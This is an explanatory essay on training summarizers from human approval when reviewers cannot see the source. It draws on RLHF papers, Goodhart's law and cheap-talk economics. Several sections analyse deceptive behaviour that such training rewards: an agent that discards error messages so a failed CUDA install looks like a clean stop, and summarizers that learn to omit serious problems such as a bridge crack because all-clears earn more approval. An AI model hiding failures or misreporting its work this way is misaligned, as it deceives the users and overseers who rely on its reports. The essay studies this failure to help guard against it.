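# Training summarizers on approval from reviewers who see only the summary

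## How a summarizer is trained on approval, and what its reviewers can see

A summarizer is a language model that turns a long text, the source, into a short one. The source can be a forum post, a novel or the record of a day's work by another program. Developers can train a summarizer to imitate summaries that people have written. They can also train it on approval. The model writes summaries, reviewers (people or other models) judge them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that reviewers liked. When the reviewers are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With either method, developers want the summary to be faithful, meaning that it states what the source supports and keeps what matters in it.

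Suppose a reviewer scores a one-paragraph summary of a 200-page bridge inspection from 1 to 7 without seeing the inspection. The summary is clear and well organized, and it describes the bridge as sound apart from some surface rust, so the reviewer gives it a 6. But it omits a crack in a load-bearing joint, recorded on page 140 of the inspection. A version that mentioned the crack might have scored higher or lower, but not because it was true, since the reviewer had no way to check. The summarizer would still be trained on both scores.

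### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop step by step. The researchers, at the AI company OpenAI, used posts from the forum site Reddit, where users often end a long post with their own short summary, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They first trained a language model to imitate these summaries, and this supervised model was the starting point for the later steps.

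Next they collected judgements. For each post they sampled summaries from several models, added the poster's own, and sent them in pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better of the two. But the later reinforcement learning ran through a million summaries, far more than people could read, so the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict what the labelers would prefer. Its loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

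$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ (0 or 1) marks the one that the labeler preferred, so $y_{1-i}$ is the rejected one. $D$ is the dataset of human judgements, and $E$ is the average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two summaries' scores into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers $y_i$. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss for the pair is about 0.69. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the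 team shifted the scores to make the user-written summaries average 0.

In the last step the summarizer writes, the reward model scores, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the summarizer towards whatever scored well. The full reward for a summary is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

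$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y|x)$ is the probability that the summarizer in training, with parameters $\phi$, writes $y$ when given $x$ (papers call this model the policy). $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the supervised model, which stays fixed. The logarithm, averaged over the summarizer's own outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far its output distribution has moved from the supervised model's. $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, and the summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters ended at a KL divergence of 18, so the penalty subtracted about 0.9 points of reward on average. The penalty discourages the summarizer from collapsing onto one style of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too small, reward keeps rising while labelers judge the summaries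 to be getting worse.

The post $x$ appears in both formulas, but it affects $r_\theta$ only if it affected the labelers' judgments.

### The data and the headline result

The filtered dataset contained 123,169 posts of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each with a user-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half the posts came from a single forum about relationships. The reinforcement learning runs used a larger pool of 287,790 posts, because that stage doesn't need user-written summaries to imitate. The labelers supplied 64,832 comparisons.

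In the final evaluation, labelers compared each model's summaries with the user-written ones. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer's output 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer, trained the same way as the smaller summarizer, did better than both. Part of the lead came from length, because the summarizers had learned to write close to the upper limit and labelers liked the extra coverage. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length statistically, the preference dropped by about 5 points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model over the user-written summaries.

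This training loop produces summaries that people prefer, but those summaries may not be faithful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, which for a summarizer is faithfulness. The human reward is the approval that actual reviewers give. The training reward is the automatic stand-in for that approval, and training optimizes it directly.

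Optimizing a stand-in for a goal can fail to serve the goal itself, a hazard known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. He remarked in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"; according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on its scores then brings longer answers that are no better. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which treats the measure as the goal plus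 a random error, the severity of the problem depends on how the errors are distributed. Only a very weak form of the law holds when the errors are normally distributed, but when extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so further optimization does harm.

### Who saw what

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to "a reader who can only read the summary and not the post". Their labelers also saw the post, but only after reading two summaries alone and writing a "naive interpretation" of what each seemed to mean. Each labeler then compared the summaries as accounts of the post, on a 9-point scale running from confidence in one to confidence in the other.

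Writing a naive interpretation helps labelers notice vague wording in a summary. Someone who has just read the post will fill in a missing name or an unclear "she" without noticing, and the researchers found that this step brought out ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. It doesn't reveal false statements or omissions, because a summary can be fluent and clear while describing events that never happened or leaving out a point. Labelers can find those errors only when they compare the summary with the post. The written interpretation should help here too, since it records the impression the summary gave, which can be wrong even when each sentence is defensible.

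Each comparison yields one verdict on several qualities and doesn't record whether either summary is good. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to those earlier in the list, so accuracy came third. In one of the paper's examples, a woman writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never says, but it also covered her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but missed most of the story. Four of seven labelers chose the inaccurate one. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often labelers preferred an inaccurate summary.

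In a separate exercise, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The rubric capped accuracy at 5 if the summary contained anything, however small, that was not in the post. The summarizers trained on approval beat the supervised models on all four measures, and by the most on coverage. The raters were the project's own labelers, which is a reason for some caution, but they applied an explicit standard and could read the post.

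There is also a sign that the source had got into the reward model. Given a post, its real title and a random title from the same forum, the two main reward models preferred the real one 97 to 99% of the time. Both titles read equally well on their own, so only the post could separate them. (Matching topics would be enough to pass this test. It does not show that the reward model could spot a subtle misstatement.)

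### Labelers who had the text and took a shortcut

An earlier OpenAI project used much the same loop with less success. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarizers on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using 60,000 human labels for each dataset. They told labelers to read the text, choose the best of four summaries and penalize any that included information from outside the text. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

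Labelers loved this. They preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. The copying did have one real virtue: when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 accurate, against 8 and 19 for supervised models, which paraphrased and often got names or events mixed up. Copying may simply have been the easiest way to satisfy an instruction to be accurate. But Ziegler and colleagues did not think that this explained why labelers ranked the copies above competent human summaries. They suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copied text, since such a check is quick. That is a conjecture about how the labelers worked, though the agreement figures fit it. Choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, a researcher and a labeler picked the same one 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%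 and two researchers agreed 61% of the time. (The body of the paper puts researcher–labeler agreement at 46%, which in its appendix is the rate between two labelers.)

The shortcut did little damage to accuracy because a sentence copied from the source usually stays true. But it depended on having the source, because a reviewer without the text cannot tell copied sentences from invented ones.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap between what researchers meant by quality and what labelers rewarded. They collected labels in large batches, whereas the earlier project had needed very fast turnaround. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one well-studied subset and about 73% across the training data. Labelers chose between only two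 summaries, so chance agreement is 50% and these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 38%. A better comparison is with the researchers' agreement with each other, which was 73% on the same subset.

### Four viewing conditions

Reviewers can have anything from the whole source to none of it, and four conditions cover the cases that matter here.

In the first, *source read in full*, the reviewer (here called a source-reading reviewer) reads everything the summary is meant to represent. The labelers on the 2020 Reddit project come close, in large part because the posts were short. A 512-token post is around 400 words and takes a couple of minutes to read. Even so, their comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work.

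The second condition, *source available under a time limit*, arises with longer sources. Wen and colleagues gave people a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading the passage at an ordinary speed would take about fifteen minutes, so they could look things up in it but not read it all. The model was answering a question rather than summarizing, and the time limit applied to the people who evaluated the outputs, not to those whose judgements trained the reward model. But a reviewer checking a summary under a time limit has the same problem, because the evidence is available but what the model wrote influences which parts of it the reviewer checks.

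In the third condition, reviewers see *excerpts only*, as in book summarization. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used books averaging over 100,000 words. Collecting judgements from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point, so the researchers split each book into passages, had a model summarize each passage, then had it summarize the combined summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model was given at that step, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of model-written summaries at higher levels. An error in one of those summaries became part of the text that the next summary had to be faithful to.

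Labelers can't detect some errors from an excerpt alone. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeler who saw only that passage would have had little reason to object. At the end, the team had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the finished summaries. Their ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level, which seems right, though summarizing a whole book well is also harder than summarizing a chapter.

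In the last condition, *summary only*, the reviewer judges the summary without access to the source, as in the bridge example. This amounts to doing the naive interpretation and then stopping. It can happen without anyone planning it. A person who asks for a summary to avoid reading the document, and then clicks a thumbs-up button, is a summary-only reviewer. If the developer trains on those clicks, they enter the reward in the same way as a labeler's careful comparison.

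## What approval measures when the source is hidden

We can use the training loss to work out what a reward model would learn if every judgement came from reviewers who see only the summaries. The one substantive assumption is that a reviewer's choice between two summaries depends only on those two texts.

### What the reward model learns

Suppose a reviewer who sees summaries $y_0$ and $y_1$ prefers $y_0$ with probability

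$$p = \sigma\big(g(y_0) - g(y_1)\big)$$

where $g(y)$ is a number for how good summary $y$ looks on its own, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the training loss. The source $x$ is missing from this expression because the reviewer never saw it. The reward model does receive it, and gives the two summaries the scores $r(x,y_0)$ and $r(x,y_1)$. Write $d$ for the first score minus the second. Over many such judgements, the average loss on this pair is

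$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this expression in $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which means $d = g(y_0) - g(y_1)$. The same holds for every pair of summaries of $x$. It follows that $r(x,y) - g(y)$ is the same number for all summaries of $x$, and calling that number $c(x)$ gives

$$r(x,y) = g(y) + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ can be anything because it shifts the scores of all summaries of a source equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The other term doesn't depend on the source. A reward model trained this way could receive all 200 pages of the bridge inspection and, even when perfectly fitted, score the all-clear above the warning by the same margin whether or not page 140 records a crack.

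This is a result about the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. The logistic form matters less than it may seem. If reviewers choose in some more complicated way, the source still gives no help in predicting their choice once both summaries are known. (The best-fitting scores may then vary a little from source to source, but only because different sources supply different pairs to fit.)

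$g(y)$ can still reflect what reviewers know. An engineer who reads that a century-old bridge has no wear will mark the summary down without opening the inspection report, so the reward model can learn what is plausible. If reviewers see part of the source, such as its title, the model can also learn whether the summary fits that part. But it can't learn more than that from their choices. In Stiennon and colleagues' title test, a reward model of the form $g(y) + c(x)$ would pick the real title about half the time, whereas their model, trained on the choices of labelers who had read the posts, picked it almost always.

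One serious objection is that a reward model starts out as a language model that may already have some grasp of whether a summary matches a text, and with limited labels it might settle on that feature instead of the exact $g(y)$. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, the hope that a capable model will learn what its less capable supervisors meant rather than what they rewarded. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes it as relying on the model's built-in tendencies to steer learning towards the true goal when the feedback points elsewhere. The derivation doesn't rule this out, but it does make it hard to rely on, since every additional batch of summary-only labels pulls the reward model back towards $g(y) + c(x)$.

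The summarizer, meanwhile, still reads the source. Under the KL penalty, the summarizer that earns the highest total reward is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

and $c(x)$ has cancelled. Everything that ties the summary to the source comes from the supervised model. Approval then multiplies the odds of a better-looking summary over a worse-looking one by a factor that is the same for every source. Suppose the supervised model, given the bridge inspection, mentions the crack nine times in ten, and the all-clear scores 0.1 higher than the warning. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4, and the trained summarizer mentions the crack only 55% of the time. With no penalty at all, the best strategy would be to write the single most appealing summary for every document.

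### Approval as expected value

So far $g(y)$ is just a number. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give it content by modelling what a reviewer thinks is behind the part they can see. Their setting is an agent that acts in an environment over several steps. Call the full record of a run $s$ and its true worth $G(s)$. The reviewer sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s'|O(s))$, a probability for each run $s'$ that might have produced it. The reviewer then scores the run by its expected worth under that belief:

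$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = E_{s' \sim B(\cdot|O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Averaging $G(s)$ over the runs that an agent with policy $\pi$ produces gives $J(\pi)$, the policy's true value. Averaging $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ over the same runs gives $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which is how good the policy looks. In their Proposition 4.1, Lang and colleagues show that when each run always produces the same observation, and comparisons are unlimited, ordinary RLHF favours the policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof inverts the logistic function, much as above, and recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant. (There is one constant for everything here, where the summarization loop had one per source, because reviewers in this model can compare any two runs.)

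The paper's main example is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The reviewer reads the log. Installing both is worth 11, installing the driver and stopping is worth 1, and installing the driver but visibly failing to install CUDA is worth −4. But the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log mentions only the driver and is identical to the log of an agent that stopped there. The paper adds an adjustable penalty for hiding a failure. If that penalty is 1, a hidden failure is worth −5.

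If a reviewer sees a log that mentions only the driver and thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure, the run scores −2, the average of 1 and −5. Admitting the failure would have scored −4, so the agent scores better by hiding it. If CUDA installs successfully on half of all attempts, the honest policy is worth 3.5, which is also how it looks to the reviewer, while the hiding policy is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5. The honest policy looks better to the reviewer only when they think the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six. Lang and colleagues also trained small simulated agents on choices by a synthetic reviewer, and the agents switched from hiding to honest logging where the formula predicted. This result checks the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

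Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation produces no output, so a reviewer may suspect that the agent skipped it. The agent can prove that it installed NumPy by turning on detailed logging, but this fills the log with text that the reviewer would rather not have. If the reviewer is distrustful enough, RLHF trains the agent to produce the cluttered log.

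The formal definitions of these two failures use two kinds of error. The overestimation error of a run is $G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is defined the same way for $G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be their averages under policy $\pi$. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning that reviewers overrate it more and it looks better to them. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that it gives up real value so that reviewers underrate it less.

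Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy that is the best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$. Compared with a truly optimal policy that is not the best by $J_{\text{obs}}$, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes a few lines. For any policy,

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that RLHF selects raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side can go up only if $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls, which are the two failures. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. When the worse policy looks best, reviewers' error must have shifted in its favour by at least the loss in true value.

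The theorem describes what a suboptimal policy must look like but doesn't show that RLHF will produce one. A policy can also mislead reviewers without being worse. In another of the paper's examples, training selects the best available action even though reviewers overrate it. In an example closer to summarization, the agent can't control its starting state, but RLHF may still teach it to hide a bad one or to give up real value to reveal a good one. A summarizer is in much the same position because it can't control the facts it has to report, such as the crack in the bridge.

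### From log files to summaries

Lang and colleagues assume that the reviewer's observations depend, by fixed rules, only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does. This leaves out cases like one they mention, in which an AI manages someone's savings and assures the owner that they are growing when they aren't. A summary is the same kind of case, because the AI tells the reviewer what happened.

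The mathematics stretches to cover it if the finished text counts as part of the state. The state is then the pair $(x,y)$, source and summary, and the observation is $y$ alone. Let $V(x,y)$ be the true value of summary $y$ for source $x$, and let $B(x'|y)$ be what the reviewer believes about the source after reading the summary. Then

$$g(y) = E_{x' \sim B(\cdot|y)}\big[V(x',y)\big]$$

and the results above carry over, given three assumptions.

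Lang and colleagues assume that reviewers score a summary by its expected value, with some random noise in their choices. They acknowledge that real people don't do this, but regard the assumption as favorable to RLHF.

Reviewers must also judge each summary separately, which is natural when they rate one at a time but less so when they compare two. A reviewer who sees a warning next to an all-clear for the same inspection has a reason to doubt the all-clear. Pairing could therefore weaken the pressure to hide problems, provided that at least one of the two summaries mentions the problem. Fewer pairs will contain a warning as training makes warnings rarer.

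The most important assumption is that the belief $B$ stays the same while the summarizer changes. With the installation log, the reviewer's belief rests partly on how software behaves, which training doesn't alter. But training directly changes when the summarizer writes all-clears, and what an all-clear implies about its source depends entirely on that.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of sources contain a serious error. The summarizer writes either an all-clear or a warning, and never warns when there is no error. Readers value a true all-clear at 1, a true warning at 0.8, perhaps because it gives them work to do, and a false all-clear at 0. The summarizer initially misses or omits 10% of the errors.

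At the start, 70% of all summaries are true all-clears and 3% are false ones. A reviewer who knows this from experience values an all-clear at 0.70/0.73, or 0.959. Average approval is then $0.73 \times 0.959 + 0.27 \times 0.8 = 0.916$. This equals the true average value, so reviewers are right on average and see nothing wrong.

When the source contains an error, a warning receives approval of 0.8 and an all-clear receives 0.959, so training makes the all-clear more likely. If reviewers keep their initial belief throughout training, this gap never closes, and the summarizer eventually gives an all-clear for every source that contains an error.

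| Errors hidden | Approval if beliefs stay fixed | True value | Worth of an all-clear to a reviewer who knows the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.911 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| 10% (start) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| 50% | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| 58% | 0.939 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 100% | 0.959 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Approval has risen from 0.916 to 0.959 while true value has fallen from 0.916 to 0.70, so a developer who watched only approval would see steady improvement. This is deceptive inflation as defined above, and it satisfies Li and colleagues' inequality. Reviewers undervalue a fully honest summarizer by 0.029 and overvalue one that hides everything by 0.259. This shift of 0.288 exceeds the 0.24 lost in true value.

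None of this requires the summarizer to intend anything. The first 10% of hidden errors may be oversights, in which the model failed to notice page 140. Those summaries still get more approval than the warnings do, and training makes whatever gets more approval more likely. The end point doesn't require skill either, because a summarizer can always write an all-clear without finding the error first. Lang and colleagues' definition of "deceptive" doesn't require intent. They count a behaviour as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome, and they treat separately the scenario in which an AI plots against its overseers.

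Lang and colleagues examine whether a learning system could correct for what reviewers can't see. They prove that even in the best case, where the system knows the reviewer's belief exactly, the feedback may still fit several different value functions. In simulations on their installation examples, a system with this knowledge found the best policy in three of the four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. The approach is less promising for summaries, because each summary yields only one number, an average over the sources that might lie behind it. If an all-clear scores 0.959, more summary-only approval can't show whether the reviewer cares about truth and expects 95.9% of all-clears to be true, or values every all-clear at 0.959 whether or not it is true.

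### When reviewers catch on

Reviewers may not keep their initial belief for long, because when a bridge closes, people who relied on an all-clear learn that it was false. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the analysis by Lang and colleagues leaves out such later consequences because it stops at the end of the interaction. Suppose reviewers always know the current share of false all-clears, and developers keep refitting the reward model to new approval data.

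An all-clear is worth less as the summarizer hides more errors. If it hides a fraction $h$ of them, an all-clear is worth $0.7/(0.7 + 0.3h)$, which drops to 0.8 when $h$ reaches about 58%. Training increases hiding below that rate, because an all-clear still gets more approval than a warning, and reduces hiding above it. The rate therefore settles near 58%, with approval and true value both at 0.80. Reviewers are right on average but still worse off than when they started. They discount every all-clear, including the 80% that are true, because they can't tell which are true.

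Economists have studied this situation since Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who writes to an uninformed receiver. Messages in their model are what the field calls cheap talk. They cost nothing to send, and any message can go with any state of the world, so the receiver has to judge them by what the sender stands to gain. Sobel and Crawford show that when the two sides want somewhat different things, the sender never conveys the exact truth in equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour). The sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

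Suppose a bridge's soundness is a number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount $b$, the bias. Exact reporting can't last, because if the receiver believed the reports, the sender would add $b$ to each one. The sender can still credibly report which of several coarse intervals the number falls in, because exaggerating would mean jumping to the next interval, which would raise the estimate more than the sender wants. Wolitzky (2024) shows in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that each interval in this case is $4b$ longer than the one below it. In the exact solutions that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tabulates, a bias of 0.01 permits seven intervals. A bias of 0.12 permits two, below 0.26 and above it, so the receiver learns little more than "bad" or "not bad". At a bias of 0.25 or more, only a babbling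 equilibrium remains, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as one where the message doesn't depend on the facts and the response doesn't depend on the message.

A summarizer trained on approval has a cruder aim than this sender, because it earns approval for its text regardless of how sound the bridge is. Wolitzky notes that such a sender must be indifferent among all the messages it ever sends, since otherwise it would send only the ones that earned more. This is why hiding stops where the two scores meet, at 0.80, and why some information still gets through. In the worked example, warnings stay credible because a warning earns no more than an all-clear, so the summarizer gains nothing by inventing one.

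*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that when receivers can verify claims, a sender may withhold information but can't lie. This applies to reviewers who have the source, but reviewers who see only the summary can't check even a direct quotation from page 140.

The 58% figure assumes that reviewers update perfectly, which people don't do. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight or discounted information too strongly. If reviewers in the worked example moved only halfway from their initial belief to the truth, they would still score an all-clear at about 0.83 when every error was hidden. That is higher than the 0.8 for a warning, so hiding would rise to 100%, as it does with fixed beliefs.

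### When the pressure vanishes

The summarizer gains from hiding an error only if an all-clear earns more approval than a warning. Reviewers could remove this incentive by valuing warnings more or by trusting all-clears less. If a warning scores 0.8, the incentive disappears when reviewers think at least a fifth of all-clears are false. The five-in-six threshold in the installation example is the same condition.

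Closing the gap is hard because a summary-only reviewer can't check warnings either. If warnings score higher than all-clears, training will favour inventing them. If the two score the same, training favours neither hiding errors nor reporting them, so the summarizer keeps whatever habits it got from imitation. If reviewers keep updating, the scores also have to be equal when the summarizer is already honest and an all-clear earns its full score of 1. A warning that scored 0.95 would still leave hiding at about 12%.

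The pressure also disappears when reviewers know exactly how the summarizer behaves and reason perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$, so a summarizer that looks better to these reviewers is better, but they note that the assumption is unrealistic.

For $J_{\text{obs}}$ to equal $J$ in the comparison that matters, training has to compare whole policies, with reviewers' beliefs already adjusted to each one. The honest policy would then score 0.94 and the policy that hides everything would score 0.70, so training would favor honesty. In the last section, training compared individual summaries, and hiding rose to 58% even though reviewers knew the current hiding rate. Every all-clear received the same score at any given moment, and one more false all-clear had almost no effect on what reviewers believed about all-clears in general. Hiding a problem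 therefore always earned a higher reward until the scores met.

Economists distinguish cheap talk from persuasion with commitment, where the sender fixes a rule for what to send before seeing the facts and the receiver knows the rule. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that cheap talk is the better model for AI advisors, since they usually write after seeing the input and can't commit to a policy that others could verify. Ordinary reward models have the same limitation, because they give a text the same score whichever summarizer wrote it. To find out how often a summarizer hides errors, someone has to compare summaries with sources, for example through random audits, and then the source is no longer hidden.

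### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Hiding errors is the simplest case because the summarizer has only two possible outputs. Real summaries vary in many ways at once. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes in general terms what happens to qualities that a reward omits. Lang and colleagues note that a reward based on limited information could omit qualities in this way.

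In their model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person wants more of. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute can require lowering another. The person gives a machine a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes. By Theorem 1, if the machine's optimization of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

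One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can go below zero, optimizing only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises from 10 to 14.1, while true value falls from 20 to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts from a less balanced state, true value rises at first and then falls.

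The loss isn't always large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the end state in their Theorem 1 may even be optimal. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. Roughly, changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must make that state either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

A reviewer who sees only the summary can't check its faithfulness, so faithfulness is the attribute that approval omits. The reviewer can see clarity, confidence and reassurance in the text, and these compete with faithfulness for space and tone. For example, a sentence about the crack takes up words and makes the summary less reassuring. Whether the loss is bounded depends on what people do with the summary. It is bounded in the worked example because a false all-clear is worth 0, the lowest possible value. An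 engineer deciding whether to keep a bridge open might assign a false all-clear a much lower value.

The weak point in applying Theorem 1 to summaries is its assumption that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the rest. Some ways of looking good are also faithful. If copied sentences, like those from the summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained, happened to read well, even a reviewer who saw only the summary might reward them. Experiments are needed to measure how much approval a real summarizer loses by being faithful.

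Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some arrangements avoid the loss. If the machine keeps the omitted attributes exactly where they were, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. The KL penalty is only loosely similar, since it limits how far the summaries drift overall but doesn't specifically protect faithfulness. The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. If the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough, this guarantees improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. But in that model, the person sees the full state of the world before choosing each new proxy, and for a summarizer that state includes the source.

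## What happens as training pushes harder on the reward

The derivations so far assumed a reward model that predicts approval exactly. Real reward models only approximate it, because they learn from a limited number of comparisons between summaries written by earlier models. Training then pushes the summarizer towards summaries unlike any in those comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately pushed too far to find out at what point the reward model's scores became useless.

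### Overoptimizing the Reddit summarizer

For this experiment they used an earlier version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the eventual total. They trained summarizers against it with different values of $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. A lower $\beta$ lets the summarizer move further from the supervised model. The KL divergence was 3.8, 9.4 and 19 at $\beta$ values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and it reached 250 for the most extreme summarizer. Labelers, who had the posts as usual, then compared each summarizer's output with the user-written summaries.

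The summaries improved when training optimized lightly for the reward. As optimization grew stronger, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers' preference for the summaries lagged behind the prediction and then fell. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

Nearly all the summaries at a KL divergence of 250 follow one template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something wrong, usually despite a "reasonable compromise offer". Then come three question marks, the damage the behaviour is "negatively effecting", an obscenity and "pls halp". One user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics, and the summarizer turned this into a complaint about a "28yo dude" who keeps putting off his hobby. Stiennon and colleagues correctly note that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, but the template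 also contains factual claims. The compromise offer appears in summaries about a broken fridge, a colleague who watches Netflix all day and a roommate who pockets rent, although the users' own summaries of those posts don't mention one.

There is a plausible explanation for "pls halp". In tests on the final reward models, the team added "What should I do?" to user-written summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the version with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually do want advice, so a plea at the end of a summary usually matched the post. A reward model that had learned to like pleas would have been right on most of its training data, and would then have rewarded them everywhere. (This is a guess about the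 cause, since the team ran the test on a later reward model than the one it overoptimized.)

The early reward model's training data also included few summaries like the ones it was now scoring. Some came from lightly optimized summarizers, but none of these had moved a distance of more than 3.2 from its starting point. For the next version, labelers judged more than 8,000 pairs of summaries written by the summarizers at distances of 9.4 and 19.

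### Length and word overlap

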